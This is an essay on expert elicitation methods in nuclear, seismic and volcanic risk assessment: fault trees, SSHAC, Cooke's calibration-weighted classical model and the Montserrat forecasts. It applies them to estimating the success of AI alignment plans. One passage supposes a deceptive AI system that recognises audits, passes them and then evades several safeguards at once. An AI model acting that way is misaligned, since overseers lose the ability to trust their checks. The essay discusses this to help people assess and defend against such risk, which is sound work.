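Rasmussen's team would have called this accident a transient (an upset that forces a reactor to shut down) followed by a small loss of coolant and human error. They had found that all three contributed substantially to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this finding.

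The accident therefore supported the study's ranking of dangers, and the NRC now gives probabilistic risk assessment, as engineers call the method, a major role in regulation. The accident gave less support to the study's absolute numbers. At the estimated rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in the 659 reactor-years the reviewers had used was about 3%. At one in 4,000, the top of the stated range, it was about 15%. A single partial meltdown is some evidence that the estimate was too low, but not proof.

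### NUREG-1150

In 1990 the NRC completed a new assessment, known as NUREG-1150. It covered five plants, each with its own analysis, whereas Rasmussen's team had extended results from two reactors to a hundred. The analysts again needed expert judgment, for example on whether the containment building would survive if a molten core broke out of its vessel. A review for the NRC had found that most earlier studies relied on the common sense of the experts involved and made little use of specialists in elicitation. The first draft of NUREG-1150 had similar weaknesses, so the project team redesigned the process. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, set out its principles, which included diverse experts, proper training and clear documentation. In outline, it worked like this:

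1. The project staff picked questions that mattered to the overall risk and that data and computer models could not settle.
2. They chose experts with different views and backgrounds, so that no one laboratory or school of thought would determine the answer.
3. Specialists taught the experts to express their beliefs as probabilities and warned them about common errors, such as giving ranges that are too narrow.
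4. The staff presented the evidence. The experts then had time to do their own analyses, and could split a question into whatever parts they found natural.
5. The experts met to discuss their reasoning but gave their probabilities in separate interviews, which made it easier to disagree with a forceful colleague.
6. The interviewers wrote up each expert's numbers and reasons, and the expert checked them.
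7. Analysts averaged the experts' probability distributions, giving each expert the same weight. They then ran the risk calculation many times with values drawn from these averages, so that the uncertainty carried through to the final result.

They averaged the experts' whole distributions rather than their best guesses, which matters when experts disagree. Suppose one expert is sure that a containment building will fail at a pressure of 6 to 8 atmospheres, and another is sure it will fail at 12 to 14. The average of their best guesses is 10, which both rule out. The average of their distributions puts half the probability on each range, so a reader can see the disagreement.

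The NRC also asked for a formal peer review of the 1989 draft. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* counts the elicitation process among the study's major contributions. The process fixed much of what had gone wrong with WASH-1400, and outsiders could now see what each expert had said and why. But the project staff did not score the experts on questions with known answers, so there was still no way to tell from outside whose numbers deserved more trust.

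### Two studies of the same sites

An earthquake can disable several safety systems at once, so analysts need to know how often strong shaking will hit each reactor. Large earthquakes are rare in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains, and experts disagree about what causes them and how the shaking spreads. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated for the NRC how often strong shaking would occur at 69 nuclear sites, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, made separate estimates for most of the same sites.

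Both groups published in 1989. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the groups' mean estimates differed significantly at most sites, while their medians differed much less. The disagreement caused years of trouble because the choice between the studies affected policy.

The groups had used experts differently. Livermore questioned its experts one at a time and combined their answers. EPRI put geoscientists into teams to judge where earthquakes would start, and its own analysts chose and weighted the models of how strongly the ground would shake.

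One of Livermore's five experts on ground motion, known as Expert 5, predicted much stronger shaking than the others. Livermore's results were extremely sensitive to this expert's answers, particularly for sites on rock. To see how this can happen, suppose four experts estimate that damaging shaking will hit a site once in 100,000 years and a fifth estimates once in 1,000 years. The median is still once in 100,000 years, but the mean is about once in 4,800 years, and the fifth expert accounts for 96% of it. If the fifth expert's estimated rate were instead 100 times lower than the others', the mean would hardly change.

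Expert 5 explains only part of the gap. Livermore's experts were also much less certain about how often earthquakes happen, and in some cases EPRI's teams assumed that the zone around a site would have no earthquakes above magnitude 5. Both groups' programs gave similar results when analysts fed them the same inputs, so the software did not cause the gap. When Livermore consulted its experts again in the early 1990s, its mean estimates fell and came closer to EPRI's.

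### How SSHAC responded

The NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in 1993 to recommend a better method. Its chairman, Robert Budnitz, had served on the Lewis review. Budnitz and colleagues concluded that studies disagreed mainly because of their procedures rather than the underlying science. This was an informed judgment that they had not demonstrated, because they had studied both projects closely but chose not to look for specific errors in either.

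They gave experts separate roles. A proponent argues for a particular theory. A resource expert knows a particular set of data, such as a map of local faults. An evaluator weighs all the theories, including those of rivals. One person can switch roles, but everyone should know which role they are playing. In a study of an alignment plan, a researcher acting as a proponent could argue that auditors will catch deceptive models. When acting as an evaluator, the same researcher would have to say how much weight the opposing view deserves.

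Someone also has to take responsibility for the result. SSHAC called this person or small team the integrator, and defined four levels of study:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The integrator reads the literature and weighs the competing models |
| 2 | The integrator also contacts proponents and resource experts |
| 3 | The integrator brings those experts together to debate |
| 4 | A facilitator leads a panel of evaluators and combines their judgments |

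Sponsors choose the level based on how contentious and important a question is and how much money they have. They can also mix levels. For a large bridge in Illinois, they might pay for a Level 3 debate about prehistoric earthquakes and settle everything else at Level 1.

At Level 4, each panel member first gives their own distribution. They then estimate the distribution that the whole informed scientific community would give if it had seen the same evidence. The facilitator aims for agreement on this second distribution, which is easier to reach than agreement about the earthquake hazard itself. In SSHAC's workshops, experts disagreed about which model of ground motion they would use if they could use only one, but their answers were very similar when they spread weights over all the models.

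To deal with outliers like Expert 5, SSHAC let the facilitator depart from equal weights. An expert who holds a view alone on a panel of five gets a fifth of the weight, but might still be alone on a panel of nine, and would then get only a ninth. But with the numbers above, cutting the fifth expert's weight from a fifth to a ninth moves the mean only from once in 4,800 years to about once in 8,300. To get close to the median, the facilitator would have to give this expert almost no weight, which could be disastrous if the expert was right.

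SSHAC also recommended participatory peer review, in which reviewers follow a study from early on and can object while there is still time to change it. Reviewers who see only a draft of the final report may find a fatal flaw after the money has run out. The committee accepted that reviewers lose some independence by taking part.

The method has lasted, and the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, completed in 2018, draws on projects in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan. It gives much more guidance on Level 3 studies, which have a team of integrators but no separate panel of evaluators. It describes the goal as capturing the "technically defensible interpretations" of the evidence, which doesn't require anyone to guess what a whole scientific community would think.

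### Judgment without scores

SSHAC's process does well on Cooke's requirement of accountability, but it has no empirical control. The facilitator screens evaluators for credibility and watches how they behave in discussion. This screening would probably have admitted the seven internationally known engineers whose ranges all missed the height at which an embankment failed. A panel can also agree completely on how opinion in its field is divided, even when most of the field is wrong.

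Budnitz and colleagues did not rely on a formula because they thought no mathematical model was good enough to account for everything important, including how far experts rely on the same data. Declaring one expert better than another is also hard to defend to a regulator. And they expected discussion to remove many of the differences that weights would otherwise have to handle, because some disagreements are misunderstandings. This happened in their workshops, and one participant called it "astonishing" how much everyone now agreed.

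These are good reasons not to let a formula decide everything, but the experts could still be tested. A facilitator could see each evaluator's calibration score and then judge how to use it. Seismologists could predict the shaking recorded in moderate earthquakes they had not yet studied, which is close to the real question. Whether weighting experts by such scores improves the result is a separate question, which Cooke's performance weighting tries to answer with data.

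One of SSHAC's goals was for results to stay stable for five to ten years unless important new evidence appeared. That stability is valuable to a regulator, but a stable estimate can still be wrong. Agreement after discussion is also ambiguous, since people may have understood each other or may have given in. The committee warned against forced consensus for this reason, but without test questions a facilitator can judge which has happened only by impression.

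### A reactor has a parts list

The NRC's general guidance on elicitation, *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024), recommends expert judgment when data are sparse or don't apply, when uncertainty is great, or when the problem is too complex to model accurately. An alignment plan presents all of these difficulties, and the people assessing it lack much of what nuclear analysts had to build on.

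Lewis and colleagues thought fault trees work well only with adequate data and a deep understanding of the system's engineering. Rasmussen's team knew what every valve was for and roughly how often valves fail. AI developers can list their audits and monitoring systems, but they have no comparable blueprint of how a trained model reaches its decisions. They can measure how often an audit catches a planted flaw in today's models, but applying that rate to a much more capable model is a far bigger extrapolation than extending results from two reactors to 98 others. Lewis and colleagues thought even the reactor extrapolation added uncertainty that Rasmussen's team had not estimated.

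A valve also doesn't behave differently when someone is testing it, but a deceptive AI system might pass its audits because it recognises them, and then get around several safeguards at once. Its deception would be a common cause of failure, like a power supply shared by two pumps, except that the system could look for weak points. The closest equivalent at a reactor is sabotage, which Rasmussen's team left out of their calculation.

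Earthquakes are a closer comparison than reactors, since they have no blueprint either. Seismologists can estimate how often large earthquakes occur from records of many small ones, using a well-tested statistical relationship between the two. Alignment researchers have no such relationship between the small failures they can observe and an AI takeover.

The nuclear methods could still help find the largest sources of risk, which is how they served reactor safety best. While working on WASH-1400, Rasmussen's team found that a problem with a check valve was the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in one type of reactor, and operators had fixed it wherever it applied by the time of the Lewis review. Finding and fixing the problem didn't require a reliable overall probability. An alignment team could likewise draw a fault tree to find the one assumption that most of its safeguards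 share, and give only upper and lower bounds where it has no data.

Livermore and EPRI each had qualified experts and a documented process, but someone who read only one study would have had little reason to suspect how much its mean depended on who was asked and how. Anyone commissioning an overall probability that an alignment plan will succeed could therefore pay for two panels that work separately.

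## How does weighting experts by tested performance work?

Roger Cooke's classical model tests experts, whereas SSHAC's facilitators judged them by their credentials and their conduct in discussion. An analyst asks each expert the target questions and usually about ten seed questions, scores the seed answers against the true values, and gives high scorers more weight on the targets. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) gives the formulas and the results of the first 45 panels. The model is called classical because, as in classical statistics, the analyst treats each expert's answers as a hypothesis and measures how well the data support it.

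### Scoring calibration

For each question, the expert gives three values, called quantiles, that she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. For example, she might be asked what share of planted flaws auditors will find in a test model. If she answers 20%, 40% and 60%, her median is 40% and her 90% credible range is 20% to 60%.

The three values divide the scale into four bins. If her probabilities are right, true values will land in these bins with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). After *N* seed questions, the analyst works out the share *s* of true values that landed in each bin and measures the mismatch with

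*I*(*s*; *p*) = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ).

This quantity, called relative information, is zero when the observed shares match her probabilities exactly, and it grows as they move apart. If her probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2*N* · *I*(*s*; *p*) roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Her calibration score is the p-value, which is the chance under this distribution of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. A score near zero means that bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the mismatch.

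Here are two invented experts who have each answered ten seed questions:

| | Lowest bin | Second bin | Third bin | Highest bin | 2*N* · *I*(*s*; *p*) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10.6 | 0.014 |

For Expert A, each outer bin adds 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.05) = 0.069 to the sum, and each inner bin adds 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.45) = −0.047. The total is 0.044, and multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. Expert B scores badly mainly because half of the true values fell outside B's 90% ranges, but the score also counts other mismatches, such as too many true values on one side of the median.

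Expert A's 0.83 is the highest possible score on ten questions because a bin can't hold 4.5 true values, as Hanea and Nane (2021) point out in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. Every possible result is at least as far from the expected counts as A's, so the exact p-value would be 1. The chi-square curve gives 0.83 instead because it fits poorly with so few questions.

Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into small gaps between scores. In one of their examples, two experts give identical 90% ranges for ten questions and differ only in four medians. One expert gets those four medians exactly right but scores 0.39, while the other scores 0.83. This happens because the formula counts a true value equal to the median as falling below it. For the expert with the exact medians, it therefore counts six true values between the bottom of the range and the median, and two between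 the median and the top.

### Scoring information

An expert whose ranges are so wide that they contain all ten true values, with five above the expert's medians and five below, still scores 0.55 for calibration. The analyst therefore also scores how concentrated each expert's answers are.

For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains all the experts' quantiles and the true value, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. The comparison is with a distribution that spreads probability evenly over this interval. If *r*ₖ is the fraction of the interval that lies in an expert's bin *k*, her information score for the question is

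Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ),

and her overall information score is the average over the seed questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. If she halves her range by answering 40, 50 and 60, she scores 1.14. Range width isn't everything, though. Another of Hanea and Nane's experts answers 15, 17 and 75 and scores 1.15, because this expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

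### Turning scores into weights

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. Suppose Expert A has an information score of 1 and Expert B, whose ranges are about a third as wide, has an information score of 2. The products are 0.83 and 0.028, so A gets about 0.97 of the weight and B about 0.03. Calibration mostly determines the weights because it typically varies by several orders of magnitude within a panel, while information varies by a factor of about three. Experts therefore can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

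Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off, α, get no weight. Cooke needed the cut-off to make the weights a proper scoring rule. Even then, honest answers are sure to maximize an expert's expected weight only over a large number of seed questions.

The theory doesn't determine α, so the analyst's software tries different values. For each one, it pools the remaining experts, scores the pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and multiplies the pool's calibration by its information. The analyst normally uses the α that gives the highest product. In a common variant, an expert's weight also varies by question and is higher where her range is narrower.

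The pool is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions:

*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ₑ *f*ₑ(*x*) / Σ *w*ₑ.

To see how much the weights can matter, suppose the target question is what share of dangerous flaws auditors would find in a much more capable model. Expert A answers 20%, 40% and 60%, and expert B answers 70%, 75% and 80%. If the analyst spreads each expert's remaining probability evenly up to 100%, A gives a 4% chance that auditors would find more than 70% of the flaws, and B gives 95%. The pooled chance is 49% with equal weights, but 7% with weights of 0.97 for A and 0.03 for B.

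The analyst shouldn't average the experts' quantiles. Here, that would produce a 90% range of 45% to 70%, which is narrower than A's range even though the experts strongly disagree. Colson and Cooke found that averaging quantiles with equal weights gave a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of 33 studies.

### Nine experts on the Great Lakes

Ships entering the Great Lakes through the St Lawrence Seaway have brought invasive species. In 2012, Rothlisberger and colleagues set out to estimate what this had cost. To do so, they had to estimate what fishing and other activities would have been worth if the seaway had never opened. They used the classical model because those values can't be observed.

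According to Colson and Cooke, nine experts answered 13 seed questions and 41 target questions. The seed questions covered quantities such as the weight of fish that commercial boats landed in 2006 and the number of days people spent fishing for sport. Government agencies published the answers after the interviews. The target questions included the same quantities in 2025, with and without the invasive species.

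All nine experts had strong credentials, but their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to between one and two in a billion. The expert with the lowest calibration score also gave the most informative answers to the target questions, so a reader who trusted the most confident expert would have trusted the worst calibrated one. Only two experts received any weight, about 0.65 and 0.35. The equally weighted pool had a calibration score of 0.044, and the performance-weighted pool had a score of 0.928.

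The choice of weights affected the final estimates less than one might expect from these scores. The two pools had similar medians, but the 90% ranges were on average 34% wider with equal weights. Rothlisberger and colleagues used the performance weights to estimate a total loss of about $138 million a year.

### Most experts do badly

The Great Lakes panel was not unusual. Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies that analysts carried out for clients between 2006 and March 2015. Only 87 of the 320 experts had calibration scores above 0.05, whereas about 304 would have if all of them had been well calibrated. More than half of the experts scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) describes an extended set of 49 studies, in which 133 of 516 experts scored above 0.05.

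These experts worked in fields with far more data than alignment, including volcanology, infectious disease and aviation safety. There is no obvious reason to expect alignment researchers to state their uncertainty better. They might do worse, or their experience with forecasting contests might help, but nobody can know without testing them.

Equal weighting corrects much of the overconfidence. When experts give narrow ranges but disagree with each other, averaging their distributions produces a wide one. In the 33 studies, the lowest calibration score of any equally weighted pool was 0.04, while about a fifth of the studies had no individual expert above 0.05. An analyst can therefore improve on most individual experts by averaging their distributions without scoring anyone, so performance weighting is worth the extra work only if it does better than that average.

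### Does it beat a plain average?

Performance weighting usually beats equal weighting on the seed questions, with a higher product of calibration and information in 31 of the 33 studies. But Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, objected in 2008 that this comparison is unfair, because analysts choose the weights using the answers to those same questions. Ideally, they would compare the two methods on the target questions, but they hardly ever learn the answers to those.

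Clemen instead removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and checked how well the new pool predicted the answer to that question. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Other researchers applied the same approach to 28 studies and found a significant advantage, but found none when they extended it to 40.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. In their example, one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. Their weights depend on how well they predicted past tosses. After five heads and five tails, the weights are equal and the pool gives tails a probability of 0.5. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight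 of the second, and the pool gives the missing tail a probability of only 0.32. Removing any other toss has a similar effect, so the pool looks much worse than it is.

This example is less convincing than it seems, because it assumes exactly five heads and five tails. If a fair coin instead produced eight heads and two tails, the same procedure would make the pool look too good. Averaged over all the sequences a fair coin could produce, the procedure correctly measures how well weights from nine tosses predict the remaining toss. A better reason to distrust Clemen's results is that 14 studies are too few to detect a moderate advantage.

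In a larger test, Colson and Cooke used 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights, scored both pools on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over every way of splitting the questions. A study with ten seeds has 45 such splits. Performance weighting scored better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. In the extended set it scored better in 42 of 49 studies, which would happen about twice in ten million times.

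Performance weighting kept its advantage on held-out questions, but the advantage was much smaller. The performance-weighted pool's product of scores was typically 3.4 times that of the equally weighted pool on the questions that set the weights, and 1.4 times on the held-out questions. The whole advantage came from narrower ranges. Performance weighting was less well calibrated, with an average calibration score on held-out questions of 0.43 across the 49 studies, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. Cooke and colleagues consider this a small loss for much more informative answers, and for many decisions they are probably right. It matters more for an alignment estimate, where false precision is a bigger danger than vagueness.

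The product of calibration and information is also Cooke's own measure of quality, so a different measure is useful. In 2014, Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani compared the pools' medians using an earlier set of studies and found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the true value in 74% of held-out predictions. The 75 million predictions reused the same few hundred questions in different combinations, so their number makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

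Performance weighting helps most when the panel includes a well-calibrated expert. When the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, the pool's product of scores on held-out questions was typically 2.1 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights, compared with 1.2 times when the best expert scored lower. The numbers of experts and seed questions mattered less. An analyst can check the best expert's score before choosing a method. Colson and Cooke suggest that equal weights might be better when performance weights score higher only on the questions used to set those weights.

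Much of this evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) is a small comparison from outside the group, in which experts were asked about a planned trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. Under SHELF, experts give individual judgments, discuss them, and then agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. SHELF did better than both the classical model and equal weights, and all three did better than the individual experts. This was only one elicitation, but it supports SSHAC's view that discussion can improve judgments in ways that weights cannot.

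### When one expert gets everything

The version of the model that keeps weights constant across questions gave all the weight to one expert in 15 of the 33 studies, and the version that lets weights vary did so in 13. A sponsor who paid for a panel of ten may be unhappy to receive one person's opinion, and critics of an alignment estimate would ask who that person was.

Which experts receive weight can also depend on a few seed questions. Cooke and colleagues describe a 2018 panel on ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. They recalculated the weights using every set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them ranged from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues conclude that testing on held-out questions supports the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

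Defenders of the model reply that an expert with zero weight can still be useful. Zero weight usually means that adding her answers to the best expert's would make the pool worse, or that others have already contributed what she knows. Hanea and Nane give an example in which removing an expert with zero weight lowered the pool's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3, because her quantiles had helped set the interval for measuring information. But that drop is about as large as the gap they say should not count as a real difference between experts.

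Analysts can also choose a less strict cut-off. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) lists two alternatives to the usual one: a fixed α of 0.05 or 0.01, or an α low enough to give every expert some weight. The analyst has to choose before seeing the results. Otherwise, experts no longer have the same incentive to be honest, and outsiders may suspect that the analyst chose the cut-off to get a preferred answer. Even the lowest α might not change much. In the worked example, Expert B passes it but still gets only 3% of the weight.

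### How many questions does it take?

In 2015, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe doubted that analysts could measure expertise well enough for unequal weights to bring any significant benefit. Williams and colleagues report their estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, far more than the ten or so that experts usually make.

*The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), a reply in the same journal issue, objects that their evaluation did not use the extensive public data on how experts had performed. Those data matter because the differences between experts are usually much larger than 0.1. Within a panel, the best and worst calibration scores generally differ by a factor of at least 10,000.

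Ten seed questions are enough to find badly overconfident experts, but not to rank the reasonably good ones. Suppose an analyst flags any expert for whom three or more of the ten true values fall outside the expert's 90% ranges. The analyst will flag 7% of experts whose ranges catch 90% of true values, 32% of those whose ranges catch 80%, and 95% of those whose ranges catch only half. Cooke accepts this limitation and describes ten seed questions as a compromise between making coarse distinctions and exhausting the experts. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 when there are no more than 35 target questions and the experts have a full day.

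Bolger and Rowe could still be right if the large differences were mostly luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the answers to each seed question among the experts in each panel, creating imaginary experts who each had a mixture of real people's answers. If real experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages in about 2 or 3 of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

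This is strong evidence that some people are consistently better than others at questions of the same kind. It justifies giving very little weight to an expert who scores one in a billion, but not splitting the weight 0.65 to 0.35 between two good experts, as happened on the Great Lakes. For an alignment panel, the most defensible use of the scores may be to drop or down-weight the worst performers and weight the rest equally. The analyst would have to show that the seed questions were relevant to the target questions. Asking experts to rate each other would be faster but is not an adequate substitute for testing them, because such ratings predict performance poorly.

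### A plan succeeds or fails

All the studies above asked about quantities, such as tonnes of fish or the height of the sea. The success of an alignment plan is a yes-or-no event, so an expert gives a probability instead of a range. Cooke proposed a version of the model for events, in which experts assign each event to a category such as 10%, 20% or 30%, and the analyst checks how often the events in each category happen. But Hanea and Nane note that analysts have rarely used it and that it needs many more seed questions.

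Testing experts on quantities and applying the resulting weights to their probabilities for the plan assumes that people who are good at giving ranges are also good at judging events. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one type of task carries over to another, and they advise against mixing quantities and events in the same study. If A gives a 1% chance of takeover and B gives 50%, the weights from the worked example produce about 2.6%, while equal weights produce 25.5%, so the assumption can change the result about tenfold.

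The obvious alternative is to score experts directly on the probabilities they give to events, using a proper scoring rule such as the squared penalty. Another is the logarithmic rule, under which the penalty is −ln of the probability an expert gave to whatever happened. If she believes *p* but states *q*, she adds to her expected penalty

*p* ln(*p* / *q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*)),

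which is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise.

Both rules encourage honesty, but Cooke argues that rewarding honesty is different from rewarding quality. An expert who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads gets the same total penalty whether the coin lands heads 50 times in 100 or all 100 times. He also describes a badly calibrated weather forecaster who gets a better total under the squared rule than a perfectly calibrated one.

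A poorly calibrated forecaster can score better than a well-calibrated one. Suppose two forecasters each give a 40% chance of rain on 500 days and a 60% chance on another 500. For the first, it rains on 40% and 60% of those days respectively, and the average squared penalty is 0.24. For the second, it never rains on the 40% days and always rains on the 60% days, and the average penalty is 0.16, where lower is better. The second forecaster knows more about the weather, and someone who had seen the record could make excellent use of the forecasts, but anyone who took the stated probabilities at face value would be badly misled. People will probably take a published probability for an alignment plan at face value, so an analyst should check calibration separately from the total score.

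Rare events also make it hard to tell which expert is better. Suppose one expert gives each of 20 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.01% chance. Even if the first expert is right, there is an 82% chance that none of the disasters will happen. In that case, her total squared penalty is 0.002 and the other expert's is almost zero. If they also give 60% and 70% to an ordinary event that happens, their penalties on that one question differ by 0.07, which is 35 times the gap from all 20 disasters.

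The logarithmic rule is more sensitive to small probabilities, but it can't make up for a lack of evidence. If none of the 20 disasters happens, the result favours 0.01% over 1% by only 1.22 to 1. If one of them does happen, that event alone favours 1% by 100 to 1. Without such an event, it would take about 300 questions to favour 0.01% by 20 to 1.

Probabilities nearer 50% are much easier to test. Suppose one expert gives each of a series of independent events a 30% chance, another gives each a 60% chance, and one of them is right. On average, about 16 events are enough to favour the right expert by 20 to 1. An analyst could therefore test experts on intermediate results, such as whether a new auditing method will beat an old one by a given date. A short list of such questions can show whether an expert's 60% forecasts are reliable, but not whether their probability of takeover should be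 1% or 0.01%.

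## How did weighted expert judgment fare with volcanoes and ice sheets?

Testing weights on held-out seed questions is a substitute for comparing the pooled forecasts with what happened. Scientists advising on a Caribbean volcano could make that comparison because they forecast a year or less ahead and kept doing so for well over a decade. Other experts have used the same method to forecast how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, but nobody can check those forecasts until 2050, the earliest date they cover.

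### Scoring the scientists on Montserrat

In 1976 a volcano on Guadeloupe seemed about to erupt, and the authorities moved much of the population away for several months. The expected eruption never came. Scientists quarrelled in public during the crisis, and volcanology lost credibility. Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo later proposed that volcanologists use Cooke's classical model in such emergencies. Soon afterwards, in July 1995, the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat became active after 400 quiet years. *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) describes how the scientists there became the first to use a structured elicitation during an eruption.

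In the first decade, more than 70 scientists and technicians worked on monitoring the volcano, and nearly all of them answered the seed questions. The team had written these in a hurry in the first weeks of the crisis. One asked what percentage of deaths worldwide had been caused by pyroclastic flows, which are avalanches of hot gas and ash that kill almost everyone in their path. Another asked what a well-known evacuation had cost. Such questions test how well people judge volcanic hazards in general, not whether they can forecast this volcano. Cooke and Goossens note that performance on almanac questions does not predict performance in an expert's own field, and some of the Montserrat seeds are uncomfortably close to almanac questions.

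The highest weight in the group was 48,000 times the lowest. To narrow the gap, an analyst can calculate the calibration scores as if there had been fewer seed questions, so that a bad result lowers an expert's score less. Halving the effective number of questions cut the ratio to 174, and using a third of the number cut it to 27. Aspinall also prefers a cut-off low enough to give every expert some weight. Cooke (2008) remarks in *Response to discussants* that this is not really consistent with the theory of scoring rules but has worked well in practice.

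Aspinall had practical reasons for keeping everyone in the pool. Local technicians often knew the volcano better than visiting scientists did, and a traditional hierarchy would probably have ignored them. People also answered semi-confidentially, which made it easier to say what they believed about a life-or-death question. Including everyone made the pooled answer less informative, because it had to cover more of the extreme answers.

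### The questions at each meeting

The UK government appointed a risk panel, which made its first full assessment in December 1997. The government replaced the panel with a Scientific Advisory Committee in 2003. Aspinall and Wadge (2015) explain in *Risk assessment case history* that the committee usually met every six months. Members reviewed the observatory's data, computer models and the history of similar volcanoes. They then gave probabilities for 10 to 30 scenarios, usually for the year ahead. The scenarios included explosions, sideways blasts and large collapses of the dome of lava that had built up on the volcano.

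In a typical question from *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013), the committee estimated the probability that, under current conditions, the first significant development within a year would be a fresh flow of lava. Its pooled answer was 34%, with a range of 6% to 66%. A single outcome can be some evidence for or against the 34%, but it is almost no evidence about whether the range was right. An assessment expired as soon as anything significant happened at the volcano, because the conditions behind the probabilities no longer held.

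The advisers also used a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that links possible causes to observations through probabilities, to work out in advance how new evidence should change a forecast. In one example, the network gave a 23% chance that the eruption would restart. If instruments showed that the ground was swelling from deep below and that gas output was high, the chance rose to 42%. If they also detected low-frequency earthquakes, it rose to 63%. With an alignment estimate in this form, readers could see which research results should change it and by how much.

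### From forecasts to exclusion zones

Analysts fed the pooled probabilities into a computer simulation, which drew possible courses of the eruption at random and estimated how many people each would kill. After many runs, they plotted the chance of at least 1, 10 or 100 deaths on a chart that also showed the risks from hurricanes and earthquakes. They could also rerun the simulation with a different boundary for the exclusion zone, to show officials how much an evacuation would reduce the risk. The committee gave the annual chance that the volcano would kill an individual living in a given area, and compared it with the risks of everyday hazards and jobs. It published its reports within a few weeks.

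It is hard to say how much this influenced decisions. The observatory gave day-to-day advice and recommended changes to the hazard level, the main trigger for restrictions. The authorities never formally told the committee why they moved a boundary. Aspinall and Wadge acknowledge that few if any of these decisions can be traced to specific advice from the committee, though most were consistent with the risks it had estimated. No one in authority had decided how much risk was tolerable, so even a perfectly accurate probability could not have determined where a boundary should go.

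Several later flows travelled further towards populated areas, and Aspinall and Wadge think these flows could easily have hurt or killed people if officials had not updated the restrictions. When they wrote, the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997, when a flow killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone.

### Comparing the forecasts with events

Aspinall and Wadge tested 110 of the forecasts against what happened, using the Brier skill score from weather forecasting. It compares the squared penalty for a forecast with the squared penalty for a baseline forecast:

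skill = 1 − (penalty for the forecast) / (penalty for the baseline).

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast worse than the baseline scores below zero. Suppose the baseline for the question about fresh lava is 50%. The committee's 34% scores 0.53 if no lava comes and −0.74 if it does.

Aspinall's slides report that 84 of the 110 forecasts (76%) beat the baseline. Among the 75 that mattered most for people's lives, 61 beat it (81%), compared with 23 of the other 35 (66%). The 14 life-critical forecasts that did not beat the baseline included some about important threats.

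How impressive this is depends on the baseline, which Aspinall and Wadge call "uninformed" without giving its value. Weather forecasters can use the long-run frequency of rain as a baseline, but a volcano that has been quiet for 400 years has no comparable record. If the baseline was 50% for each event, it was easy to beat. For example, if one scenario in five comes true, someone who knows only that and gives every scenario a 20% chance beats the baseline on 80% of the questions. An average skill score, or a list of how often events happened at each stated probability, would be more informative than a count of how many forecasts beat the baseline. The 110 forecasts are also not independent, since they all concern one volcano and many repeat a question from an earlier meeting.

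The Montserrat scientists also report that no hazard surprised them or was larger than their scenarios allowed for. This suggests that their list of hazards was fairly complete, which is reassuring because the mechanics who saw an incomplete list of reasons why a car won't start overlooked much of what was missing. But the Montserrat team had the advantage of revising its list every few months while watching the volcano.

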